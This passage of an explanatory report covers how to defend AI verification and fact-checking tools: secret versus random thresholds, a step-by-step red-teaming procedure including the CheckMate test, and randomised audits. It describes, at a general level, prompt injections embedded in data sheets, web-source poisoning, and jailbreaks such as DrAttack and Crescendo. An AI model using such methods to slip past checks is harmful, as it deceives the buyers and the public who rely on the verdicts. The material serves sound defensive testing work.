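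People can often infer the threshold even when it is kept secret. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026) models criminals who watch which accounts the authorities freeze and estimate the threshold from the least suspicious account frozen. They then split their transfers, change the timing or open new accounts.

Keeping the rule secret can even increase the decision-maker's mistakes. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies applicants who can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones. In the worst case, mistakes grow by a factor of about 1/(1 − γ), where γ, between 0 and 1, measures how long applicants remember old rules. When γ is 0.9, the factor is about ten. This is partly because applicants who misjudge the rule may change their details for no benefit, which makes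 them harder to classify. The result assumes that some fixed rule would judge everyone correctly even after they adapted to it, but there may be no such rule for a tool facing well-disguised filings.

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) calls the extra error from secrecy the "price of opacity" and identifies conditions in which openness is better. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) reports that secrecy reduces errors in other conditions. A reasonable compromise for a compliance tool is to publish what a filing must contain, so that honest filers can comply, and to withhold the scores.

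Scores can guide an attacker even when the threshold is secret. The attack in *JevBreak* used the reported probabilities to decide which wording to try next. In cases where the initial probabilities gave it almost no guidance, its success rate fell from 62% to 26% on one model, but only from 89% to 88% on gpt-6-luna. The model was also nearly certain of another answer in these cases, so the drop may be partly because they were harder to attack.

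Varying the threshold at random makes it harder for a violator to aim just below it. If the regulator applied the low threshold to a random 30% of filings and the high one to the rest, it would get about 218 false alarms, and a violator who aimed just under the high threshold would face a 30% chance of a flag. In the game analysed in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016), the defender has to randomise, and the attacker mostly imitates normal behaviour. Geary and Gouk (2025) prove in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* that the best random rule is always at least as accurate as the best fixed one, and sometimes more accurate.

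With random thresholds, two identical filings can get different results, which a regulator may find hard to defend. A violator could also resubmit a filing until it was assigned the high threshold, so the tool would have to use the same threshold for every version of that filing.

Setting thresholds by risk class is easier to justify because it follows from the cost rule. If a missed fault costs 5 units in a decorative part and 500 in a brake, the thresholds are about 17% and 0.2%. Elkan's illustrative figures for card fraud imply that a bank should refuse a $100 payment when the chance of fraud is above about 15%, and a $10,000 payment when it is above about 2%.

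Different attacks may also need different thresholds. *Inference-Layer Security* (2026) found that choosing the most probable label classified many rare attacks as harmless, and that setting a separate threshold for each attack type helped. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) proposes a threshold of 0.25 for most prompts and 0.03 for those that resemble DrAttack, a jailbreak that splits a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. None of its 2,000 harmless test prompts scored above 0.027, so a threshold of 0.03 for every prompt would have caused no false alarms on that test. But those prompts came from a standard benchmark, and real users' prompts could score higher, as they did for Tehabsim and colleagues.

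An attacker may try to have their input assigned to the class with the most lenient threshold. *Reflex-Guard* decides when to apply the stricter threshold based on the wording of the prompt, which the attacker chooses. A buyer can avoid this by taking the risk class from its own order, which says whether the part is for a brake, instead of from the supplier's description.

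## How is a verification tool red-teamed?

Operators usually choose filters and thresholds by testing them against known attacks, so the results are a poor guide to how well the tool will withstand attackers who adapt. Red-teaming means attacking one's own system, under agreed rules, to find its failures before an outsider does. With a verification tool, the red team also has to show that the attack, rather than an ordinary error, caused the wrong verdict.

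### The procedure, step by step

Suppose a buyer wants to test a tool that reads suppliers' data sheets and checks whether parts withstand 90 degrees.

**The team names the harmful outcomes before testing**, so that it can't later count every odd output as a successful attack. The tool might pass a part that withstands only 80 degrees, reject a competitor's sound part, or stop working. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, calls a forced wrong result an "integrity violation" and a loss of service an "availability breakdown". Its other two categories are privacy compromises, such as leaking a rival's price, and misuse, where someone gets round the owner's restrictions.

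**The team defines the attacker's access.** The NIST taxonomy distinguishes people who can send queries, change documents or web pages the system reads, alter its training data, or alter the model itself. A supplier normally controls only its own file, while anyone can query a public fact-checker. The team must also decide how much the attacker knows about the tool and how many attempts to allow. An attack with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts (1 − 0.95²⁰).

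**The team should build a clean and an attacked version of each item, differing only in the attack.** Here, the clean version would be an honest data sheet for an 80-degree part, and the attacked version would be the same sheet with an embedded instruction. The team should also include sheets for parts that meet the rule, some with genuine corrections, to test whether the tool rejects honest paperwork. To test a fact-checker against source poisoning, the team can add a planted document to a saved copy of the search results, which avoids publishing a falsehood on the live web.

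Testers run the clean and attacked sheets several times each, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. If the tool flags the clean sheet in ten runs out of ten but the attacked sheet in only four, the attack probably made the difference. If it flags the clean sheet in only five runs, it often fails even without the attack.

After scoring the results and repairing the tool, the team repeats the old attacks and then writes new ones, preferably with knowledge of how the repair works. New attacks are needed because the tool may have learned to block only the examples in the first test. The team should also retest the unrepaired version at the same time, because a tool that searches the web can improve without being repaired. Full Fact found that some chatbots corrected their errors within days, often citing Full Fact's own articles.

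### The CheckMate test

CheckMate is a volunteer-run service in Singapore that checks suspicious messages, images and links people send it on WhatsApp. A language-model agent searches the web, opens pages or scans links until it is confident of its judgement, then writes a report. The user receives a short summary.

The British firm Advai tested CheckMate in 2025 as part of a pilot run by the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, the pilot required an outside tester and an application that was live or about to be. The tester had to examine the whole application, not just its underlying model. Advai looked for three kinds of failure:

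| Failure | Effect on the user | What Advai tried |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassification | CheckMate verifies a harmful fake message | Many variations of a message, exhausting the agent's tools, harmless-looking context, disguised text |
| Denial of service | The user gets no answer | Using up resources, and harmful content aimed at the review step |
| Harmful output | CheckMate sends the user harmful content | Role-play, storytelling and other jailbreaks |

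Advai began with 450 benchmark prompts, taking 300 from PINT and 100 from BIPIA, two existing test sets of prompt injections, and supplying the other 50 itself. Its experts then wrote 386 prompts covering text, images and images with captions. Finally, language models produced 380 variations on the experts' examples, which Advai ran as 1,112 queries to estimate how often the failures occurred. The AI Verify Foundation describes "a rerun and backoff varying between 3 and 10" for this stage, but running every prompt three times would have taken 1,140 queries, so Advai must have run some prompts fewer than three times.

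Every query carried a code for its input type, objective, experiment, run and repeat, so the testers could trace a result back to its input. They also had the system's logs, which can help with repairs because they can show whether an empty reply came from the model, a filter or the surrounding code.

Advai spent 137 hours on the work: six connecting to the platform, 115 on human evaluation and 16 building the system that generated prompts. This total excludes the significant time CheckMate's staff contributed. A small operator planning a similar test should therefore budget mainly for people rather than computing.

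According to the published case study, CheckMate was "resilient" to a variety of attacks, but neither the study nor its one-page summary gives success rates, so this could mean that one attack in 100 worked or one in ten. Neither document reports CheckMate's accuracy on ordinary messages, although accuracy in normal use was one of the risks Advai set out to test. The generated prompts were meant to measure the failures that the experts had uncovered, which suggests that the experts found some.

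The study gives no figures, so its lessons are the informed judgements of the people who did the work. One is that benchmarks were a poor guide to CheckMate's overall robustness. This is plausible, because testing with a general-purpose prompt injection does little to show whether CheckMate will accept a slightly altered bank scam as genuine. Advai found realistic messages of that kind the hardest to produce and evaluate. CheckMate accepts so many types of input that even defining an ordinary one was difficult.

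The study also attributes CheckMate's resilience more to its design than to the choice of language model. CheckMate reviews inputs and outputs separately, includes human evaluation, restricts what can go in and come out, and handles each message without a follow-up conversation. The lack of follow-up should block attacks such as Crescendo, which Vassilev and colleagues describe as starting with harmless-looking messages and building up to a jailbreak. But the study reports no comparison with a version of CheckMate that lacked these features, so it doesn't show how much they contribute.

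A scammer also has to fool both the AI and the person who receives the message. This should protect recipients when the disguise looks strange to them. It protects them less when the message is well written, because someone who consults a fact-checker is already unsure and may accept its verdict.

According to the study, too much information about a system's architecture makes the system easier to attack. CheckMate's public code repository, bettersg's *checkMate*, includes an architecture diagram. The study doesn't compare attackers who had seen such information with attackers who hadn't, so the size of the added risk is unknown. It would be safer for an operator to give its red team the diagram than to assume attackers will never see it.

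The published list of attacks has two gaps. It covers fake messages that CheckMate might accept, but not genuine ones it might reject, such as a real warning from a bank. It also doesn't mention planting false web pages for the agent to find, even though the agent searches the web.

### One set of results, four success rates

Suppose a red team gives a fact-checker 200 false claims. Without an attack, the tool correctly refutes 160, answers "not enough evidence" on 30 and supports 10. With the attack, it refutes 100, answers "not enough evidence" on 70 and supports 30. Of the 160 claims it originally refuted, 96 are still refuted, 46 become "not enough evidence" and 18 become "supported".

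| Claims counted | Only "supported" is a success | Any wrong verdict is a success |
|---|---|---|
| The 160 judged correctly before the attack | 11% | 40% |
| All 200 | 15% | 50% |

All four percentages are arithmetically correct. The 40% matters most to an attacker who only wants to stop the tool from calling a rumour false, and the 11% to one who needs the tool to endorse it. The bottom row includes errors the tool would have made without the attack. If a report gives the number of claims in each category before and after the attack, readers can calculate the rate they need.

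Failure rates in published audits also depend on whether non-answers count as failures. In NewsGuard's March 2025 audit, the rate was 34% without non-answers and 52% with them. NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) combines false claims and non-answers into a single rate of 24%, so readers cannot tell how often the chatbots gave false information.

AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025) reports that testers of another public-facing chatbot in the Singapore pilot treated over-refusal as a risk in its own right. Over-refusal means refusing to answer a relevant question that the chatbot has the information to answer. Vassilev and colleagues recommend measuring accuracy and robustness together for each new defence. For example, a repair that cut the attack success rate from 40% to 10% but also lowered accuracy without an attack from 80% to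 60% would not be a clear improvement. The operator would have to decide whether the trade-off was worthwhile by weighing the consequences of each kind of error.

**Who judges the answers.** Advai used a simple pattern-matching program to read CheckMate's classifications. Judging whether a written answer spreads disinformation is harder, so Advai used a language model and human review for that. AI Verify Foundation concludes from the whole pilot that language-model judges are necessary but need careful design and calibration by people. A word-search program can count a warning about an attack as obedience to it, as happened in the Purdue tests. A language-model judge can itself be misled if the answer it reads quotes the attacker's text. Having people score a random sample of answers, without knowing which came from attacked items, would show how often the judge is wrong.

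Red-team results depend on whether attackers may adapt. A fixed list of prompts measures resistance only to those prompts. An attacker who can see the verdict and try again will usually do better, as Ou and colleagues showed by rewording claims over ten rounds. Vassilev and colleagues say that researchers who propose a defence should also try to break it. They add that this is difficult and slow, so many defences look powerful until someone tries an attack they weren't designed for. They also warn that red-teaming and other evaluations may underestimate what someone with more time, money or luck could do.

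### Red-teaming by journalists

NewsGuard sells red-teaming in which journalists test chatbots with false stories already circulating. O’Connor (2024), in *How Journalistic Red-Teaming Can Help AI Companies Fix Misinformation Blindspots*, argues that this takes subject knowledge because false reports often have the same kinds of sources and explanations as accurate ones. The journalists use the same neutral, leading and malign prompts as NewsGuard's audits, and the malign ones ask for material such as news articles, television scripts and press releases.

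This method tests chatbots on lies that people actually spread, which a general list of jailbreaks doesn't do. But each round covers only ten claims, all of them false, so a chatbot that denied everything would get a perfect score. Like the audits, the method can't isolate the effect of a planted document.

O'Connor writes that NewsGuard's red-teaming can reduce failures by two thirds or more. This is a seller's claim about its own service, and she doesn't say whether the later tests used the same false claims or new ones. That matters because a developer could block known stories without making the chatbot any better at recognising new ones. The stories in NPR and NewsGuard's 2026 test all first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026.

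An operator could adapt this method to a dedicated fact-checker by submitting each false story as a plain claim, adding a true claim on the same subject, and testing both claims with and without planted documents in the search results.

### What NIST and EU law ask for

NIST describes its taxonomy as voluntary guidance. It provides a common vocabulary and lists defences with their known limits, but doesn't set a pass mark. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend an acceptable level of risk because that depends on the use. They advise testing again after release, since new attacks appear and models change, and designing systems on the assumption that some prompt injections will succeed. They also note that results on defences are often impossible to compare because researchers made different assumptions.

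Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is binding law but covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must be appropriately accurate, robust and secure throughout their lifecycle. Their instructions must state how accurate they are and how the provider measured this. The systems must also resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned models and inputs designed to cause mistakes.

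The article doesn't mention red-teaming or require providers to publish an attack success rate. It instructs the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, so the details depend partly on standards. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), identify shortcomings in these provisions and try to connect their legal terms with those of machine-learning research. That research also covers failures that happen without an attacker, such as a drop in accuracy when real inputs differ from the test data, which a red-team exercise alone wouldn't measure.

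It is unclear how the article applies to some attacks on verification tools. A planted web page isn't training data if the tool only reads it while checking a claim, though it might count as an input designed to cause a mistake. A supplier who prints a false temperature in a data sheet has lied to the buyer, but may not have exploited a vulnerability in the software.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the uses of these systems. For high-risk AI built into products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the leasing industry body Leaseurope. A tool that screens job applications could therefore fall under Article 15 from December 2027, but a public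 fact-checking service probably wouldn't.

### What a buyer needs from the report

A checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, includes yes-or-no questions on whether a provider has documented the system's error rates and completed robustness tests. A "yes" establishes that a test report exists, but a buyer also needs to know what is in it. To rely on a red-team report, the buyer should be able to find:

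- the exact version of the product and model, the settings, the date of the test, and whether web search was on
- who did the testing, who paid for it and who chose the attacks
- the harmful outcomes tested, the attacker's access and number of attempts, and any likely attacks the team left out
- the number of items and runs, with every type of verdict counted before and after each attack, including abstentions
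- accuracy and false alarms on honest items, both before and after repairs
- the scoring rules, and how often automated judges agreed with people
- the results of fresh attacks on the final, repaired version
- the failures that remain, and which changes to the product would require a new test

The seller can publish the results without helping attackers by describing attacks by type and keeping the working examples confidential. If the seller withholds the counts as well, the buyer has only the seller's word that the tool is robust. The buyer should also ask to test the tool on some of its own documents, in clean and attacked versions, because the seller may have tuned the tool to the items in the report.

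## What can randomised audits catch, and how many are needed?

In a randomised audit, an independent reviewer re-checks a random sample of items from real use, including those the tool cleared. This can reveal failures that a red team misses because it tests only the attacks it thinks of.

Randomised audits should sample cleared items, because any false item an attacker gets accepted will be among them. Staff who review only flagged items find false alarms but never see a substandard part that the tool marked compliant. The audit should also sample flagged items, because an attacker may instead try to get a competitor's sound part rejected.

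If a buyer always re-checked contracts above a certain value, suppliers could learn the rule and split a large order into small ones. If the buyer instead picks contracts at random after the tool has given its verdicts, a supplier can't design a document to avoid being picked.

### What 300 checks can show

Suppose 1% of the cleared items are wrong. Each random check then has a 99% chance of landing on a correct item, and the chance that 300 checks all do so is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The audit therefore finds at least one error about 95% of the time. With an error rate *r* and *n* checks,

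chance of finding at least one error = 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

By the same calculation, if 300 checks find no errors, the operator can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, because 300 checks would rarely miss a higher rate. But an attacker may need only a few wrong verdicts, and a 1% error rate would mean 100 of them among 10,000 cleared items.

Suppose an attacker has manipulated five of the 10,000 items. The 300 checks cover 3% of the items, so the audit has a 97% chance of missing each manipulated item. The chance of missing all five is 0.97⁵, or 86%, so the audit finds at least one only about 14% of the time.

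| Wrong items among 10,000 cleared | Chance that 300 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | about 300 |
| 50 | 78% | about 600 |
| 20 | 46% | about 1,400 |
| 10 | 26% | about 2,600 |
| 5 | 14% | about 4,500 |

At half an hour per check, 300 checks take 150 hours and 4,500 take 2,250 hours. A random audit is therefore a reasonable way to measure common errors, but a labour-intensive way to find a handful of manipulated items.

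These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every error. If reviewers miss half of them, 300 checks at a 1% error rate have only a 78% chance of finding at least one error, and the operator needs about 600 checks to get back to 95%.

An audit can still reveal a change that doesn't show up in the number of flags. In the earlier threshold example, disguise raised the number of violations among the regulator's cleared filings from 10 to 35. A re-check of 300 cleared filings would find at least one violation 28% of the time before the change and 68% after it. One audit wouldn't be enough to establish that violations had risen, but a series of them probably would.

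### Checking risky items more often

An operator can improve its chance of finding manipulated items by auditing risky items more often. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 cleared parts are for brakes and the other 9,000 are decorative. The buyer could check 200 brake parts (one in five) and 100 decorative parts (one in 90). If all five manipulated items are brake parts, the chance of finding at least one rises from 14% to 67%. If all five are decorative, it falls to about 5%, so the benefit depends on judging the risk correctly.

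The buyer must then correct for the unequal chances of selection when estimating the total number of errors. Each error found in a brake part counts as five, and each error found in a decorative part counts as 90. If the audit finds four wrong brake parts and one wrong decorative part, the estimate is 4 × 5 + 1 × 90 = 110 errors, or 1.1% of all cleared parts. Dividing the five errors by the 300 checks would give a misleading 1.7%. The corrected estimate is still unreliable, because a single decorative part accounts for 90 of the 110 errors.

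Every item must have some chance of being audited. If the buyer never audited decorative parts, it couldn't estimate their error rate, and suppliers would know they could safely cheat on those parts.

Uneven checking can also change how honest people behave. In Chile, government auditors made more than twice as many checks on purchases by auction as on comparable direct contracts, and found twice as many infractions. Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz (2023) found in *Distortion by Audit* that audits led officials to use auctions less, which reduced competition among suppliers. A buyer who checked detailed test reports much more strictly than brief declarations might encourage suppliers to send declarations instead.

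### When cheating stops paying

An audit can also prevent manipulation that it would be unlikely to find. Let *G* be a supplier's gain from a successful manipulation, *P* the penalty if the buyer catches it, and *p* the chance of getting caught. A supplier who gets caught pays the penalty and loses the gain, so the average return from cheating is

(1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × *P*.

This is negative, and cheating stops paying, when

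*p* > *G* / (*G* + *P*).

With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 9, the chance of getting caught has to exceed 10% to deter manipulation. If an audit detects only half of the manipulated items it examines, the buyer has to audit more than 20% of all items, or over 2,000 out of 10,000.

With 300 audits and the same detection rate, a manipulated item has a 1.5% chance of being detected. The penalty would then have to be about 66 times the gain. A buyer may find it easier to raise the penalty than the number of audits, for example by excluding a cheating supplier from future contracts. The supplier also has to know about the audits and believe the penalty will follow.

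The condition fails for attackers whom the operator can't punish. If the penalty is zero, the right-hand side is 1, so cheating is worthwhile unless detection is certain. Someone who loses an anonymous account can open another. The owners of the Pravda network have no contract with a fact-checker and little reason to fear a fine from one. Auditing the verdicts may still reveal the damage and help the operator repair the tool, but it won't deter these attackers.

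An operator could give submitters something to lose by asking for a deposit or a verified identity, although this would also exclude honest people who need anonymity. It could instead reduce the gain from manipulation by delaying payment until the audit is complete. Before imposing a penalty, it should establish who manipulated the document, since the submitter may not have known.

### Roads, town halls and tax returns

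The best evidence on whether audits deter cheating comes from government spending and tax. The people audited were identifiable and subject to local law, so they resemble a buyer's domestic suppliers more than anonymous propagandists.

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. A village normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Before construction, a randomly chosen group learned that an audit was certain, while the rest still faced the usual chance.

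Olken measured theft independently of the auditors. Engineers dug samples from the finished roads to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel the builders had used, and surveyors collected local prices and wages. The team compared the estimated cost with what each village said it had spent. It also built four short test roads to measure how much material is normally lost in honest construction.

On the main road items, 27.7% of spending was missing in villages with the usual audit risk and 19.2% in those that expected to be audited for certain. Olken puts the reduction at about eight percentage points, although one version of the analysis gave only 4.8 points, which could be due to chance. Villages that auditors visited only after construction did about as well as those they also visited during it. This suggests that the threat of an audit reduced the missing spending, rather than any corrections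 the auditors demanded.

Nearly a fifth of the money was still missing when an audit was certain. The auditors reported problems in 90% of villages, but most were breaches of procedure, such as missing receipts, and didn't prove theft. Village officials were rarely prosecuted, so although the chance of an audit in the deterrence formula was 100%, the chance of a serious penalty was much lower. Officials in the audited villages also gave more project jobs to relatives, a practice the auditors didn't examine. Similarly, a supplier who knew that a buyer's audit covered only temperature ratings could cheat on something else.

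Since 2003, Brazil's federal audit agency, the CGU, has selected municipalities in public lotteries, using the machinery of a national money lottery, and examined how they spent federal funds. Zamboni and Litschig (2018) designed an experiment with the CGU, which they report in *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction*. The agency randomly chose 120 municipalities and wrote to their mayors that it would audit 30 of the 120 a year later. This raised these municipalities' annual risk of an audit from about 5% to 25%.

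The share of audited money involved in corrupt procurement fell by about 10 percentage points, and the share of purchases with evidence of corruption by about 15. The higher audit risk had no measurable effect on the quality of health services or on compliance with the rules for cash benefits. Zamboni and Litschig suggest that procurement responded because documents can prove wrongdoing and officials can go to prison for it. Absence from a clinic is harder to prove, and the worst penalty is losing the job. Benefit recipients mostly followed the rules already, perhaps because neighbours and local officials could easily see their income and number of children.

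The procurement result depends on what the CGU's auditors found, so part of the fall could be because officials hid corruption better. Zamboni and Litschig also couldn't rule out that officials had moved the corruption to money the CGU doesn't audit, or postponed it until the risk of an audit fell again.

Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, studied the longer-term effects of the Brazilian lotteries by comparing municipalities the CGU was auditing for the first time with ones it was auditing again. Corruption was about 8% lower in places with an earlier audit, and legal action was 20% more likely. Their model attributes 72% of the reduction to fear of legal consequences. Where local media could spread the news, each additional audited neighbour also reduced a municipality's corruption by 7.5%. A buyer might get a similar benefit by telling all its suppliers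 when an audit leads to a penalty.

Ferrali and Kim, in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, found that audits improved only managerial practices among Brazilian bureaucrats in the short run, and only in highly corrupt municipalities. Predictable audits may also have weaker lasting effects. Zamboni and Litschig cite a study of Puerto Rico, where politicians could foresee the audits. Audits shortly before an election initially reduced corruption by about 67%, but the difference had disappeared by later audits.

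Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers, half of whom the authorities chose at random for a thorough audit. Random selection meant the results measured evasion among taxpayers in general, not just those who looked suspicious. According to an earlier version of the paper, the evasion rate was 37% for income that only the taxpayer reported, but 0.3% for income that a third party, such as an employer, also reported. The two kinds of income differ in other ways too, but the gap suggests that having laboratories send test reports directly could prevent more false statements than extra checks of the supplier's own file.

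### What lawyers miss when they sample only the discards

US lawyers already use random samples to check software that reads documents. In a lawsuit, each side must hand over documents relevant to the other side's requests, and may have to search millions of files. A common type of software ranks the documents, and people read only the highest-ranked ones. To estimate how many relevant documents they have missed, lawyers often draw an "elusion sample" from the unread documents.

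This sample can't reveal relevant documents that a person read and wrongly rejected. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* gives a hypothetical example with five million documents:

| Group | Documents | Sampled | Relevant in the sample | Estimated relevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read and accepted | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
| Read and rejected | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
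| Never read | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |

If the lawyers sampled only the unread group, they would assume that all 250,000 accepted documents were relevant and estimate that they had found 250,000 out of 330,000, or 76%. The samples from all three groups give 225,000 out of 605,000, or 37%.

A real comparison from June 2026 produced a similar gap. The law firm Redgrave LLP tested a generative AI tool against an older type of software working with human reviewers, on about 45,000 documents from a public archive. The task resembled compliance analysis because a document had to contain evidence related to compliance with the relevant rules, not just mention opioids or drug promotion. Cameron reports in *Gen AI TAR* that the AI found 88% of the relevant documents and the 24-person review team found 64%.

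The team's elusion sample, taken from the unread documents, contained nothing relevant, which suggested that the team had found 100% of the relevant documents. According to ACEDS, the 64% came from an expert who re-checked a random sample of the whole collection without seeing the earlier decisions. The elusion sample missed the relevant documents that the software had shown to reviewers and they had wrongly rejected. Nobody was trying to deceive either system, so the comparison measures ordinary errors, not resistance to attack.

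Courts differ on how much checking they require and who may see the results. In a 2025 order in litigation over insulin prices, a US judge rejected a plan based on an elusion sample and required a sample from the full collection. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, decided in July 2026, LinkedIn let a generative AI tool make the final decision on which documents were relevant, while people checked samples of each type of decision. The plaintiffs asked for LinkedIn's error rate and elusion estimates. According to *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026), the judge refused because the plaintiffs hadn't identified a specific deficiency. *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) notes that the court treated the tool like existing review software.

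This puts the plaintiffs in a difficult position, because they might need the error rate to show a deficiency. A company that buys a compliance tool can avoid this problem with a contract that gives it the right to audit the tool's verdicts and see the results.

### What makes an audit independent

A reviewer who reads only the evidence the tool collected may be misled by the same planted document. To re-check a fact-checker's verdict, the reviewer should run a fresh search with different queries and compare the results with the passages the tool used. Pages that repeat the tool's published verdict shouldn't count as confirmation. To re-check a supplier's part, the reviewer should ask the laboratory directly for the test report. Olken's surveyors similarly priced each village's materials using only sources outside that village, and didn't mention the road programme until the end of the interview.

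The reviewer also needs the original file and the text the tool extracted from it. Comparing the two can reveal an embedded instruction that the tool's record alone might not show.

Reviewers shouldn't know the tool's verdict until they have recorded their own. ACEDS warns of bias when reviewers know that every document they are given has already been judged irrelevant. An operator can reduce this bias by mixing flagged and cleared items in random order and removing the tool's labels and explanations.

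The people who run the tool shouldn't choose which items are audited or know the selection in advance, because they could give those items extra attention. In Brazil, CGU headquarters decides what the auditors will inspect, and the auditors get no bonus for finding irregularities. For a compliance tool, someone independent of the vendor could draw the sample after the verdicts are final.

The operator can estimate how many manipulations reviewers miss by adding some of the red team's manipulated documents to the items they review. If the reviewers catch 8 of 20, their detection rate is roughly 40%. With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 9, the operator would then have to audit about 25% of items to make cheating unprofitable. Because a test with only 20 documents gives a rough estimate, a cautious operator would audit more than that.

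When a reviewer finds a manipulated item, the operator should also check other items from the same submitter, who may have used the trick before. The operator should leave these extra checks out of the estimated error rate, because it chose the items on suspicion rather than at random.
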